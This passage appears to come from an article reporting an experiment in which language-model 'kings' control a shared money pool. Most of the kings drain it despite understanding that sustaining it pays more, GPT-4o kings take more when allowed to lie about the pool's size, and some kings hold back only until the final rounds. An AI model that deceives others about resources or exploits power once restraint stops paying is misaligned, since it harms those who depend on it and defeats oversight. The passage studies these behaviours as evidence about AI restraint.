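Most of the kings destroyed the pool, though even a selfish king had good reason not to. Suppose the other three agents take $15 each, which leaves $75. If the king takes all of it, it earns $25 and the game ends. If it takes $15, it earns $5 plus a quarter of the remaining $60, or $20, and the pool recovers to $120. It can then earn $20 in every round, or $240 over the whole game. This future income is the lasting stake in Thompson's argument.

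The models could usually work out the problem. When Borah tested six of them separately on whether it pays more to take the maximum at once or to keep the pool going, they chose correctly between 92 and 96 per cent of the time. GPT-4o-mini also answered every question about sustainable amounts correctly, yet its kings emptied the pool in the first round or two. An agent can therefore understand its long-term interest and still not act on it, which is a problem for any argument that self-interest will restrain a powerful AI. However, there were only five runs per version, and with only twelve rounds the agents had much less to protect than a superintelligence that expected to deal with people indefinitely.

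Two models, GPT-4o and Gemini 3.1 Flash, were restrained as kings. In the third version, the pool lasted all twelve rounds in every run with either model, and Gemini's kings took an average of only 15 per cent of what the others had left. But when the king could also lie about the size of the pool, GPT-4o's kings took nearly half of what was left, and the pool lasted in only three of five runs.

The king's restraint could be temporary even when it had no power to lie. In the surviving runs that Borah describes in detail, one with GPT-4o and one with OpenAI's o3, the king took very little in the early rounds and a large share in the last, when it no longer needed the pool to recover.
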